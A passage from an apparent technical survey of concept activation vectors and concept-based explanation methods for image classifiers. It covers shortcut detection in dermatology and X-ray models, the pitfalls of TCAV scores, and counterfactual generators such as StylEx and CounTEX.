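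Janizek and colleagues examined how OpenFlamingo models classify skin lesions in the Diverse Dermatology Images dataset. Adding example cases to the prompt made OpenFlamingo-3B-Instruct more accurate for patients with darker skin and less accurate for those with lighter skin. The concept vector for "tattoo" or "purpura/petechiae" (small bleeds under the skin) raised the probability of "malignant" in every setting except lighter skin with example cases in the prompt. The images that matched these vectors best showed blue or purple ink, which dermatologists often use to mark a lesion for biopsy.

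To test this, the researchers generated pictures of plain skin and added four purple dots to each. As expected from the concept scores, the dots affected the answers for darker skin with or without example cases, but affected the answers for lighter skin only when there were no example cases. In OpenFlamingo-4B, words such as "neck" and "hair" counted against malignancy. Consistent with this, pictures with a face or scalp in the background got lower probabilities of "malignant" than pictures of plain skin.

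These edits are better evidence than the scores alone because they show that the pictures' content changes the answers. But the generated pictures contained no lesions, so the size of the effect on a real diagnosis is unknown. OpenFlamingo also dates from 2023 and is much weaker than current models. The researchers did not try to steer the model by removing any of the directions from its activations, and they leave that to future work.

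The method also needs human judgement because some of its significant words make little sense. When a larger OpenFlamingo model distinguished fish from golf balls, the top 25 words for golf balls included "putting" and "dotted", but also "pantera" and "acura". On chest X-rays, "wiring" was among the top concepts for "abnormal", and the matching images showed pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads. This looks like another shortcut, since patients have such devices because a doctor already suspected illness. The researchers did not edit the images to check in this case.

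### Removing the direction of a shortcut

If a CAV captures a shortcut that a classifier uses, removing it should change the classifier's predictions. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested two ways of doing this on ResNet-18 networks. The first, P-ClArC, replaces each activation $a$ with

$$a' = a-\bigl(v\cdot(a-z)\bigr)v$$

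where $v$ is the shortcut's CAV and $z$ is the average activation of images without the shortcut. If $v=(1,0)$, $z=(0.5,1)$ and $a=(3,2)$, the result is $(0.5,2)$. Every image now has the same value along the CAV, so later layers cannot use that direction to tell images apart.

The second method, RR-ClArC, leaves the activations in place and retrains the network to ignore the direction. In its basic form, it adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

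$$L=L_{\text{class}}+\lambda\bigl(\nabla h(a)\cdot v\bigr)^2$$

The penalty is the square of the conceptual sensitivity, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

Delzer and Bender used five datasets, each with one irrelevant cue:

| Dataset | Task | Irrelevant cue |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background |
| CelebA Smiling | Smiling or not | Opacity of a watermark |
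| CelebA Blond | Blond or not | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Tumour or healthy tissue | Colour cast from the hospital's equipment |
| Follicles | Growth stage of an ovarian follicle | Size of the follicle |

For all but the last, they made two versions, each with 800 training and 200 validation images. In the symmetric version, the cue matched the class in 98% of images. In the asymmetric version, the cue appeared in half the images of one class and almost none of the other. The rarest combinations of class and cue had eight training and two validation images.

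The researchers measured accuracy separately for the four combinations of class and cue. The table gives the average and then the lowest of the four accuracies, in per cent. The last column is for counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), which adds edited images to the training data instead of using a CAV.

| Dataset | Uncorrected | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 / 1.8 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
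| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 / 12.0 | 85.2 / 63.0 | 92.4 / 81.0 | 91.5 / 78.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 / 7.3 | 65.9 / 27.6 | 68.7 / 32.6 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 / 1.0 | 65.6 / 14.3 | 80.5 / 65.4 | 86.6 / 84.4 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 / 38.2 | 74.4 / 38.8 | 74.5 / 55.8 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 / 40.6 | 77.1 / 55.8 | 78.6 / 66.1 | 87.2 / 67.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 / 9.2 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
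| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |

Removing the direction did change behaviour. P-ClArC raised the average accuracy in all nine cases, from a mean of 64.7% to 75.2%, and RR-ClArC raised the mean to 78.9%. Two standard methods that rebalance or reweight the groups without using CAVs reached 68.8% and 71.3%. The gains from P-ClArC were large for background brightness but under two percentage points for gender, a more complex cue that one direction may not capture. These gains can't all be credited to the removal, because Delzer and Bender fine-tuned the later layers afterwards.

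CFKD had the highest mean, 84.1%, but it relied on a second network, trained on balanced data, to label the edited images in place of a human expert. Neither CFKD nor RR-ClArC improved the average accuracy on the asymmetric Camelyon17 data.

Both CAV methods require someone to label which images contain the cue. When Delzer and Bender instead obtained these labels by grouping similar saliency maps, RR-ClArC's average accuracy on Follicles fell to 68.8%, below that of the uncorrected network. The settings were also hard to choose with only two validation images in the rarest groups. On the asymmetric Blond data, P-ClArC worked best at the sixth layer but scored highest on the validation images at the first.

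*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) tested a method that removes several concepts at once, using a classifier built on CLIP that distinguishes waterbirds from land birds. The method automatically found and removed internal concepts linked to land and water backgrounds. Of the methods compared, it gave the highest accuracy for waterbirds on land, the group for which the background is most misleading.

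Concepts can also guide changes to the training data. *S²COPE* (2026) used 29,967 skin images in which coloured calibration patches tend to accompany benign lesions. The method produced descriptions such as "green circular patch" without prior information about the patches, and the researchers used these descriptions to filter out affected images and retrain the classifier. Adding a patch to correctly classified malignant images caused errors in 74.9% of them before retraining and 59.9% afterwards.

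## Why a concept score can mislead

Scoring a concept involves fitting a direction, computing a score from it and interpreting the result, and each step can go wrong. The direction may represent something besides the labelled concept, such as a second concept or a position in the image. The score may pass its significance test even though the concept is irrelevant. A sound score for one layer may also not hold for the model as a whole.

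Much of the evidence comes from *Explaining Explainability*, for which Nicolson and colleagues created an artificial dataset called Elements. Each picture contains four shapes, and a program sets every shape's colour, texture, size and position. A network has to recognise combinations such as "striped triangle" or "solid red square". Because many combinations have their own class, a network can be accurate only if it uses the right properties, so the researchers know roughly what each class should depend on. Their six-layer network reached 99.98% accuracy on the standard version of the dataset.

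### One vector, several concepts

Entanglement is a fault in the direction. A CAV for "striped" is entangled with "red" if it also separates red pictures from others. If $v_1$ is the CAV for one concept, and $a_2^{+}$ and $a_2^{-}$ are the activations of images with and without another, Nicolson and colleagues call the CAV entangled when

$$v_1\cdot a_2^{+}>v_1\cdot a_2^{-}\quad\text{for every such pair of images}$$

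In practice, they look for entanglement by measuring the cosine similarity between the two concepts' CAVs.

They trained networks on three versions of Elements. In the first, all combinations were equally common. In the second, only triangles could be red, though triangles could also have other colours. In the third, red and triangles always occurred together. The "red" and "triangle" vectors were not positively similar in the first network and were slightly similar in the second. In the third, they were almost as similar as two "red" vectors fitted with different comparison images.

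The class "striped triangles" depends only on stripes and triangles. In the first network, only those two concepts scored highly across several layers, but in the second, "red" did as well. Nicolson and colleagues consider this score misleading because the network correctly classified all 2,374 test pictures that contained striped triangles, so it probably did not use colour. But the network could have treated red as extra evidence without making a mistake, because every striped red shape in the second version is a triangle. Showing it a striped red square would better test whether it uses colour.

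A concept that has no effect on a class's logit can still get the maximum TCAV score if it is even weakly correlated with a concept that does. Suppose a layer has two numbers, one that rises by 1 for triangles and one that rises by 1 for red, and the logit equals the first. If triangles are 10 percentage points more common among the red examples than among the comparison images, the difference of averages for "red" is (0.1, 1). The gradient is (1, 0), so the sensitivity to "red" is positive for every image. The TCAV score depends only on the signs of the sensitivities, so "red" scores 1, the same as "triangle", although colour has no effect on the logit.

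The "red" vectors also pointed away from blue and green. Nicolson and colleagues attribute this to how the network represents colours that cannot occur together, but the comparison images may be enough to explain it. If a network stores $k$ equally common colours at right angles, subtracting the average of all the colours from each one gives vectors whose cosine similarity is $-1/(k-1)$, or −0.5 for three colours and −0.2 for six. The negative similarities were indeed weaker in the six-colour version of Elements.

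In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the concept vectors closest to "sidewalk" were "bicycle", "road" and "hedge". Many of the hedge examples showed a hedge beside a path or road. Nicolson and colleagues recommend comparing the vectors of related concepts and remembering that a positive score for one concept may be due to a related one.

Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, try to remove the overlap. They fit all the CAVs together and add a penalty to the usual objective:

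$$L=L_{\text{CAV}}+\alpha\,\lVert VV^{\top}-I\rVert_F^2$$

Each row of $V$ is a CAV of length 1, so $VV^{\top}$ contains the cosine similarity of every pair. The penalty is the sum of the squared differences between $VV^{\top}$ and the identity matrix $I$, so it is zero when all the vectors are perpendicular. On 40 attributes of celebrity photographs, the method made the vectors almost perfectly perpendicular and barely reduced their average ability to separate images. The reduction was largest for "young", and a very large $\alpha$ made the vectors useless.

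To test the benefit, Erogullari and colleagues trained a network on photographs with a timestamp on 40% of blond people and 0.5% of others. A white box often accompanied the timestamp. Removing the ordinary timestamp vector with P-ClArC slightly improved accuracy on stamped photographs but sharply reduced it on clean ones. Removing the perpendicular vector gave good accuracy on both. This supports using perpendicular vectors to remove a shortcut, but not to test sensitivity. If a network represents neckties and moustaches along overlapping directions, a perpendicular "necktie" vector misses part of how adding a necktie changes the activations.

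### The position of the examples

A CAV can also depend on where the concept appeared in the example images. An ordinary CAV for a convolutional layer has separate weights for each position in the grid, so if the stripes are always on the left of the examples, the largest weights will probably be there too. In the definition of Nicolson and colleagues, a CAV depends on position if

$$v\cdot a_{\text{left}}^{+}>v\cdot a_{\text{right}}^{+}$$

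for all images with the concept on the left and all images with it on the right. To see the dependence, they calculate the length of the CAV's weights at each position, $\sqrt{\sum_d v_{ijd}^2}$, where $i$ and $j$ give the position and $d$ the channel. Positions where this length is near zero contribute almost nothing to the sensitivity.

One class added to the Elements dataset was "striped triangles on the left". For that class, concept activation vectors fitted to stripes on the left scored highly, while those fitted to stripes on the right often scored no differently from random vectors. This dependence on location was useful because it revealed that the network treats the two sides differently. When the middle or the edges of striped ImageNet examples were greyed out, the largest weights in the vectors moved accordingly. Even with whole pictures, individual vectors had uneven patterns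 of weights that changed with the random comparison images and disappeared only when averaged over many fits.

A map of these lengths is therefore a sensible check. Randomly flipping the example images can reduce a bias to one side. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues removed position from the vector by giving each channel the same weight at every position. The map does not work for transformers, but they can have the same problem. Scores from a vision transformer trained on Elements also varied with position, though less than those from a ResNet-50.

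### Irrelevant concepts that pass the test

TCAV can give false positives because its score is unstable when sensitivity is near zero, and because the t-test used by Kim and colleagues can make a trivial difference significant. In 2021, Pfau and colleagues tested TCAV on GoogLeNet with concepts they chose for being irrelevant, such as textures for the class "great white shark" and colours for the class "apron". TCAV found every concept significant at every layer tested.

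The paper's own method, Robust Concept Activation Vectors (RCAV), combines the finite step and the permutation test described earlier. The paper compares both kinds of score under three tests to find out which change mattered. The table gives the share of shark results that were significant before correction for multiple testing.

| Score | t-test | Comparison with random vectors | Permutation test |
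|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (TCAV) | 100% | 80% | 60% |
| Finite step (RCAV) | 93% | 40% | 13% |

The stricter test, which corrects for multiple testing, helped most, but it worked much better with RCAV's finite step. It lowered RCAV's rate from 13% to 0% for sharks and from 5% to 0% for aprons, while TCAV's rate stayed at 100%.

These rates are less certain than they look, because nobody knows whether GoogLeNet ignores texture when it recognises a shark. Sharks have plain skin, so stripes might well lower the logit. If they do, some of the "false" positives were real effects that RCAV missed. The percentages in the table could also have come from as few as 15 tests.

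Pfau and colleagues also tested RCAV and TCAV on Textured Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures whose surfaces they replaced with patterns such as spirals and zigzags. They blended a little of another pattern into each test picture and ranked the pictures by how much the prediction changed. RCAV put 64% of pairs in the right order and TCAV 53%, where chance is 50%.

RCAV did worse on these pictures than on the tissue images because changing the texture moved the activations in different directions for different pictures. The results were informative at only two layers. A finite step corrects for curvature in the later part of the network, but it cannot help if no single direction represents the concept.

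### Layers that give different answers

Scores from two layers can disagree even if both are correct. To compare the vectors behind them, let $f$ be the part of the network that turns an earlier layer's activation into a later layer's. Nicolson and colleagues call the CAVs $v_1$ and $v_2$ consistent if, for every input's activation $a$,

$$f(a+v_1)=f(a)+v_2$$

A step along the earlier vector must then have the same effect as a step along the later one. They prove this is possible only if $f$ is linear, or linear plus a function that repeats every time the activation moves by $v_1$. An ordinary network is unlikely to have that form. For example, the ReLU, a common layer function, replaces negative numbers with zero. If $v_1$ adds 1 to an activation of 2, the output rises by 1, but if it adds 1 to an activation of −3, the output stays at zero, so no single $v_2$ can match both changes.

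For stripes in ResNet-50, CAVs from neighbouring layers had more similar effects than random vectors did, but even an optimised later vector could not reproduce the earlier vector's effect exactly. This may be because layers represent the same concept differently. Pictures generated to activate the "car" vectors contained box-like shapes for earlier layers and recognisable parts of cars only for later layers.

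This definition is very strict, and two vectors that fail it may still give the same TCAV score. An analyst will care more about how often a concept seems to support a class at one layer and count against it at another. At least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the majority for 158 of 690 concept-class pairs in Elements and 13 of 96 on ImageNet. In one Elements network, crosses appeared to support the class "solid red squares" at one layer and to count against it at the next, though shape probes were over 93% accurate at both.

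It is a mistake to treat one layer's concept score as a fact about the whole model. Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing several layers. If the scores conflict, the concept's overall influence may be unclear.

*GCAV* (He, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) instead combines the CAVs from all layers into one representation and converts it back into a vector for each layer. This made scores much steadier across layers. For "dotted" and "zebra" in GoogLeNet, the standard deviation of the scores fell from 0.218 to 0.019. However, the training objective directly penalises variation between layers, so steadier scores are not evidence of more accurate ones. In a version of ResNet-50, stripes and zigzags both had an average score of 0.597 for zebras, which suggests that the combined vectors can lose important distinctions.

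### A melanoma classifier

Nicolson and colleagues applied their checks to a ResNet-50 they had trained to detect melanoma, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.91. They used 12 clinical concepts from a dataset in which experts had labelled features such as streaks and blood vessels as regular, irregular or absent. They also labelled dark corners, dark borders and rulers themselves as possible shortcuts. For each concept, they fitted 30 CAVs with 70 concept images.

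With random comparison images, probes for the clinical concepts were only 50% to 65% accurate. Using comparison images that lacked the feature raised accuracy to 60% to 75%, but the vectors for opposite concepts then often resembled each other. For example, "regular vascular structures" had a similarity of 0.11 with "irregular vascular structures" and zero or less with every other concept. This pattern did not appear with random comparison images.

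Nicolson and colleagues suspect that the shared comparison images caused it. Both vectors point from lesions without visible vessels to lesions with them, so both probably represent the presence of vessels more than their regularity. Comparing regular vessels directly with irregular ones would be a more natural way to isolate regularity.

The TCAV scores did not reveal this problem. They were similar with both sets of comparison images, many were consistent across layers, and irregular features scored highly for malignant lesions, as a dermatologist would expect. Nicolson and colleagues still concluded that neither set of clinical vectors could give meaningful scores. A plausible score is therefore weak evidence that a CAV represents its label.

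Probes for the shortcuts were more accurate, at 80% to 90%. The "dark borders" vector relied mostly on the top of the picture. Randomly flipping the example images made the probes more accurate and produced significant scores at more layers, but the vector still relied more on the top. The final evidence was weak for dark corners and contradictory for rulers, which appeared to raise the malignancy score at one layer and lower it at a later one. The probes at those two layers differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point, so there was no good reason to trust one over the other.

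### Scoring correlated concepts together

All these methods score one concept at a time, so two correlated concepts can both get credit for the same effect. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) instead analyses all the labelled concepts together with the outcome the model predicts, and estimates how much of the variation in a layer's activations each one accounts for.

Their method first uses partial least squares, which finds patterns shared by two tables of numbers. Let $H$ contain the activations of the audited images and $C$ their labels, including the outcome. The method chooses weights $u$ and $w$, each of length 1, to maximise

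$$\mathrm{Cov}(Hu,\;Cw)$$

The method pairs a pattern in the activations with a mixture of labels, subtracts the pattern, and searches for another pair. It stops when a new pair would add less than 1% of the total squared covariance.

ICON then divides each pattern's variance among the labels. It assigns the label with the largest weight all the variance that label can explain, and assigns each later label only what it adds. These shares, plus an unexplained share, add up to 1. Suppose sex explains 50% of a pattern, and body mass index (BMI) is related to the pattern only through a correlation of 0.8 with sex. On its own, BMI would appear to explain 0.8² × 50% = 32%. ICON assigns 50% to sex and nothing to BMI. This way of dividing shared variance is a convention, and it could hide a weaker concept that the model uses.

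Rane and colleagues first tested ICON on ToyBrains, a simulation in which they knew which concepts affected the images. They trained 90 networks and measured each method's error on a scale from 0 to 1. At two hidden layers, ICON's average errors were 0.34 and 0.22, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best alternatives. At the final logit, a standard regression measure had a slightly lower error than ICON, 0.14 against 0.15. As irrelevant concepts became more correlated with relevant ones, their measured importance rose at least eightfold with linear probes but by at most a fifth with ICON. The comparison with CAVs is less fair, because the true answer was a share of variance, which TCAV scores are not.

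The second test used skin images from the ISIC 2019 dataset, with an artificial microscope lens added to between 0% and 90% of the melanoma pictures. As networks learned this shortcut, the lens's share of the explained variance in the logits rose from about 0% to 43%. Rane and colleagues then audited a network that had never seen the lens in training. In its last two layers, ICON gave the lens less than 1%, no matter how strongly the lens was correlated with melanoma in the audit images, while the linear probe gave it up to 12%.

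For a timestamp that no network had seen in training, the TCAV-based measure ranged from 0.5% to 11% depending on the set of audit images. A nonzero score is not necessarily wrong, since a network can respond to something it never saw in training, but large variation in the score for the same network is harder to justify.

The third test used brain scans from UK Biobank, a large British health study. One network identified binge drinkers with 60.0% accuracy, and ICON attributed its output mainly to sex. When Rane and colleagues retrained it on data in which sex and binge drinking were uncorrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%, close to chance. For a network that estimated age, ICON attributed about 77% of the variance in the output to age and less than 1% to all the other concepts combined. A linear probe also ranked employment status and sex highly, but further tests gave no evidence that the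 network's estimates depended on either beyond their link with age.

ICON assumes that activations encode concepts linearly, and it can't identify unlabelled concepts. The share it leaves unexplained combines the effects of unlabelled concepts and nonlinear encoding, and in the skin networks it was about 80% or more at every hidden layer. A concept's large share at a hidden layer shows only that the concept is present there. Even the network trained on images without the lens represented it in early layers and discarded it in later ones. Rane and colleagues therefore recommend following each concept through to the output and confirming the result with a separate test, as they did by retraining the binge-drinking network.

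## Explaining a single prediction with concepts

Suppose "striped" has a TCAV score of 0.9 for the class "zebra". We cannot tell from the score whether a particular photograph is among the 10% of zebra images without a positive sensitivity, how much its stripes added to the logit, or where in the picture the network detected them. Someone investigating a single misdiagnosis needs this kind of information.

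A single image's conceptual sensitivity measures the effect of adding a little more of the concept, not the contribution of what is already there. Suppose the zebra logit rises by 5 as the amount of stripes in the activation goes from 0 to 1, then levels off. A photograph with a stripe amount of 2 has zero sensitivity to stripes, even though removing them would lower its logit by 5. This problem is called gradient saturation. The sensitivity also sums over every position in the layer, so it does not show where the concept is in the image.

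Researchers have tried to explain single predictions in two ways. Attribution methods estimate how much of the classifier's output is due to a concept. Counterfactual methods look for a change to the image that would alter the prediction, and many generate the changed image.

### Adding up gradients along a path

Integrated gradients, an older method for pixels, deals with saturation by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline, such as a black image, to the image itself. In the example above, the path runs from 0 to 2. The gradient is 5 for the first half and zero for the second, so it averages 2.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 5, the correct contribution. With many inputs, the contributions add up to the difference in output between the image and the baseline.

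Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, apply this to a CAV. If $a$ is the image's activation, $a'$ the baseline's and $v$ the CAV, their integrated conceptual sensitivity (ICS) is

$$\mathrm{ICS}=\bigl((a-a')\cdot v\bigr)\int_0^1 \nabla h_k\bigl(a'+\alpha(a-a')\bigr)\cdot v\;d\alpha$$

The first factor is the distance between the image and the baseline along the concept vector, and the integral is the average sensitivity along the path between them. Here $h_k$ is the probability of the class, so an ICS of 0.4 means roughly that the concept accounts for 40 percentage points of the change in probability. Unlike the contributions of single inputs, ICS values for different concepts may not add up to the total change.

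The result depends on the baseline. One possible baseline subtracts a fixed amount of the concept from the activation, so that $a'=a-\lambda v$. The formula then reduces to $h_k(a)-h_k(a-\lambda v)$, which is the finite step of Pfau and colleagues taken backwards.

Schrouff and colleagues tested ICS on pictures of red or green bars, using a network trained to tell vertical bars from horizontal ones. Colour was unrelated to orientation, and the network classified every test picture correctly. With ordinary TCAV, colour was still significant at two of the three layers. In the examples they show, the ICS for colour was close to zero, while the ICS for orientation was about 0.5 for vertical bars and −0.5 for horizontal ones. On larger networks with few concept images, ICS values could fall below 0.001, probably because many directions separate a small set of examples equally well. Adding flipped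 and recoloured copies of the concept images helped.

The researchers show results from an ImageNet classifier for three zebra photographs taken from different distances. The concept "striped" scored higher in the close-ups, and "horse" scored higher when the zebra was far away. These results are plausible, but they picked the photographs by hand.

Their user study is better evidence of practical value. They asked 78 machine-learning researchers and practitioners to guess whether a classifier's top answer was "zebra" for each of 40 pictures. Participants with no explanation were right 69% of the time, those who saw class-wide concept scores 65%, and those who also saw the ICS values for each picture 82%. The gain came mostly from pictures the classifier got right. On the 11 it got wrong, accuracy was 68% without explanations and 74% with both kinds, a difference that was not significant.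 The ICS values also come from the prediction participants had to guess, so some people may have read high values as "zebra" without learning much about how the classifier works.

### A map and a number for each concept

ICS gives no location. De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024), in *Visual-TCAV*, add one for convolutional networks, whose activations keep a grid of positions. The method takes a difference-of-averages CAV, fitted to concept images and random images, and averages it over positions, which leaves one weight $p_i$ for each channel $i$. If $F_i$ is channel $i$'s grid of activations for the image under study, the concept map is

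$$M=\mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_i p_i F_i\Bigr)$$

The method rescales the map so that 0 corresponds to a typical strong response in the random images and 1 to a typical strong response in the concept images. The map shows where the network detects stripes, whatever class it predicts.

To measure the effect on a class, the method applies integrated gradients to the layer's activations, starting from a baseline of all zeros. It keeps only the positive contributions to the class's logit and rescales them. For the class whose logit rises most from the baseline, they add up to 1, and for other classes they add up to proportionally less. The concept's attribution is then

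$$A=\sum_{\text{positions}}\hat{M}\sum_i \hat{p}_i\,\hat{G}_i$$

where $\hat{M}$ is the rescaled map, $\hat{G}_i$ contains the rescaled contributions of channel $i$, and $\hat{p}_i$ is the channel's weight, with negative weights set to zero and the largest set to 1. Suppose a zebra's flank has a map value of 0.9 and the background has 0. On the flank, one channel contributes 0.4 and has a weight of 1, while another contributes 0.1 and has a weight of 0.2. The attribution of stripes is 0.9 × (1 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1), or about 0.38.

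Averaging $A$ over a class's images gives a class-wide score. For a single image, $A$ can help explain a mistake. For example, ResNet50V2 classified a photograph of an ox as a dalmatian, and the concept "spotted" accounted for more than half of the dalmatian logit. Attributions for several concepts should not be added, though, because concepts such as "car" and "wheel" overlap.

De Santis and colleagues tested the method with a variation on the caption experiment. They trained five networks on pictures of cucumbers, taxis and zebras, with a coloured letter tag on 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the images, and measured accuracy on pictures with the wrong tags. As the networks relied more on the tags, the attributions for cucumbers and for the taxi tag closely followed the change in accuracy. TCAV scores were high for both objects and tags in the networks trained with tags, so they did not show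 which mattered more.

The network trained only on tagged pictures had learned to classify any picture without a cucumber or taxi tag as a zebra. Visual-TCAV correctly attributed almost none of the zebra prediction to the zebra tag, but it could not attribute the prediction to the absence of the other two tags, because a missing tag activates no concept map.

In another test, the researchers gradually removed each concept's direction from the last layer's activations, using 49 pairs of concepts and classes. For ResNet50V2, the logit of the paired class, such as zebra, averaged 14.2 during removal of the concepts with the highest attribution, against 18.4 for those ranked second and 18.9 for those ranked third. This supports the ranking of the vectors, but because the test removes the same vector that produced the attribution, it would give the same result even if a vector labelled "striped"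 mostly represented grass.

Another test used GPT-5, a multimodal language model, instead of human judges to measure how clearly the explanations showed whether a network relied on the object or the tag. GPT-5 chose correctly for 98% of the Visual-TCAV explanations, compared with 72% and 66% for two kinds of saliency map. The question was much easier with Visual-TCAV because only its explanations included a separate map and attribution for each of the two candidates.

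### Putting names to parts of a saliency map

Visual-TCAV covers only concepts that the analyst supplies. *ConEx* generates the list automatically. A language model proposes visual attributes for each class, such as "floppy ears" for a golden retriever, and a text-prompted segmentation model outlines them in the images. The method keeps attributes that appear in at least 15% of the class's images and cover enough of the object. For ImageNet, this left 3,602 concepts.

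ConEx computes a vector for each concept by averaging the activations of 100 outlined regions that show the concept and subtracting the average for 100 regions that show other concepts. It masks everything outside the outline at every layer, so the surroundings are less likely to affect the vector. It then makes a concept map much as Visual-TCAV does and multiplies it by a relevance map for the predicted class. The relevance map comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the class's score back through the network and divides it among the activations at each layer.

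Finally, the method blanks out the regions where the concept map is above its average and runs the classifier again. The concept's weight is the relative fall in the class's probability, so a fall from 0.8 to 0.6 gives a weight of 0.25. The method outputs a map for each concept and a weighted sum of the maps for the whole prediction.

The main evaluation reveals pixels (insertion) or removes them (deletion) in the order the combined map ranks them, and averages the class's probability over the steps. A good map gives a high average for insertion and a low one for deletion. The table shows results for ResNet50 on ImageNet, where IIA is the strongest competing saliency method and Grad-CAM is a widely used one.

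| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 54.81 | 12.74 |
| IIA | 58.03 | 9.53 |
| ConEx | 59.11 | 8.49 |

ConEx has only a small lead over IIA, and the test may favour it because ConEx's weights already come from blanking out parts of the picture. Still, dividing the map into concepts did not make it worse. But the test measures the accuracy of only the combined map, which could be accurate even if the names attached to its parts were wrong.

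In a separate comparison, replacing ConEx's concept vectors with ones made by Visual-TCAV's procedure lowered the insertion score from 59.21 to 56.98, so the outlined regions seem to help. In a user study, 58 people saw a highlighted concept in a picture and chose the matching explanation from five candidates. They were right 72% of the time with ConEx, compared with 58% and 34% for two other methods that find concepts automatically. This shows that people could recognise the concepts, but not that they could predict what the classifier would do. ConEx makes maps only for convolutional networks. For vision transformers, it gives only class-level results because each position's activation can contain information from the rest of the picture.

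### Training a generator to explain a classifier

A counterfactual image is an edited copy that shows what would have changed the prediction, such as the same cat with rounder pupils. It should look realistic and stay close to the original. Searching for the smallest change to the pixels usually fails, because classifiers are vulnerable to changes too small for people to see. Researchers therefore use image generators, which tend to produce visible and realistic changes.

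Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining in Style*, developed StylEx from StyleGAN2, a generator controlled by a long list of numbers called style coordinates. Single coordinates often control recognisable features, such as whether a mouth is open. But an ordinary generator may ignore details that matter to a particular classifier, so StylEx trains the generator with the classifier in the loop. An encoder compresses each image $x$, and the generator rebuilds it as $x'$ from the compressed version and the classifier's output $C(x)$. Besides the usual penalties for unrealistic or inaccurate pictures, training adds

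$$L_{\text{cls}}=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl[C(x')\,\|\,C(x)\bigr]$$

This penalty grows as the classifier's probabilities for the rebuilt image diverge from those for the original. The classifier itself stays fixed.

StylEx then searches for the coordinates that most affect the classifier's output. For the class "dog", it takes images that the classifier does not classify as dogs, moves each coordinate up and down, and records the change in the dog logit. It selects the coordinate with the largest average effect, sets aside the images that this coordinate affects strongly, and repeats the search on the rest. To explain one image, StylEx can show the coordinates that individually have the largest effects on its prediction, or add changes one after another until the prediction flips.

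Lang and colleagues altered up to ten coordinates for each of 1,000 images and counted how many images changed class. They also tested whether people could tell the top six attributes apart. Participants saw two animations of one attribute and picked which of two new animations showed the same attribute, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Classifier | Predictions flipped | Flipped without the classifier in training | Correct answers from people |
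|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 83.2% | 82.7% | 96% |
| Perceived age | 93.9% | 93.0% | 98% |
| Cats or dogs | 25.0% | 15.7% | 93% |
| Wild cat species | 66.7% | 18.9% | not tested |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 91.2% | 58.2% | 92% |
| Retinal disease | 100% | 0% | not tested |

Training the generator with the classifier made little difference for faces but was essential for retinal images, because without it the generator produced only healthy-looking eyes. Cats and dogs differ in so many ways that flipping 94% of the cat and dog predictions required changing 40 coordinates.

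When other participants described the changes in their own words, all of them used the word "glasses" for the strongest attribute of perceived age. This is evidence about the classifier, not necessarily about ageing, as Lang and Mosseri (2022) also point out in *Introducing StylEx*. They note that such attributes may reveal biases in the classifier or its training data. The user study shows that people see a consistent change, but a coordinate that adds glasses might also alter the skin or eyes in ways they overlook.

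### Searching among concepts described in words

StylEx leaves people to name the attributes afterwards, whereas CounTEX, introduced in *Grounding Counterfactual Explanation of Image Classifiers to Textual Concept Space* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2023), starts with named concepts. It computes a concept's direction by subtracting CLIP's vector for "A photo of object" from its vector for a phrase such as "A photo of stripe object".

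Small neural networks translate between the classifier's activations and CLIP's space. To explain why a picture is not in some target class, CounTEX translates its activation $a$ into CLIP's space, adds a weighted mixture of concept directions and translates the result back:

$$a_{\text{new}}=g_{\text{inv}}\Bigl(g_{\text{proj}}(a)+\sum_i w_i v_i\Bigr)$$

The rest of the classifier then processes $a_{\text{new}}$. The method adjusts the weights $w_i$ until the classifier predicts the target class, with penalties that favour small changes and few concepts. It outputs these weights rather than an edited image. A positive weight means that adding the concept would help change the prediction to the target class, and a negative weight means that removing it would help.

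The translation loses some information. For ResNet50, mapping back into the classifier's space gave a squared error equal to 23% of the activation's squared length. The corresponding figure for the difference between two images of the same class was 77%. The explanation therefore describes the classifier's response to an approximation of the activation.

To evaluate the weights, the researchers used labelled animals and birds to check whether the weights ranked attributes of the target class above those of the predicted class. The area under the ROC curve was 0.73 to 0.81, depending on the classifier and dataset, against 0.58 to 0.71 for an earlier method that used CAVs from images. However, the labels describe how the animals differ, and a classifier may use something else, such as the background, in which case a correct explanation based on the background would score lower.

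In one of the CounTEX paper's examples, a classifier had mistaken a hippopotamus for a rhinoceros, and CounTEX recommended adding "water" and removing "field". The researchers used a separate image editor to replace the background with water, and the prediction changed to hippopotamus. The explanation makes sense because rhinoceroses in the training pictures usually stood in fields. The edit is much stronger evidence than the weights alone, but it is a single case, and the paper reports no user study.

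### A concept layer inside a diffusion model

*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) combines named concepts with generated pictures. Its method, C-VCE, inserts a concept layer into the middle of a diffusion model's denoiser. The layer predicts the probability of each labelled concept, such as "smiling", and the rest of the denoiser receives an activation rebuilt from those predictions. The model is trained to both remove noise and predict concepts accurately.

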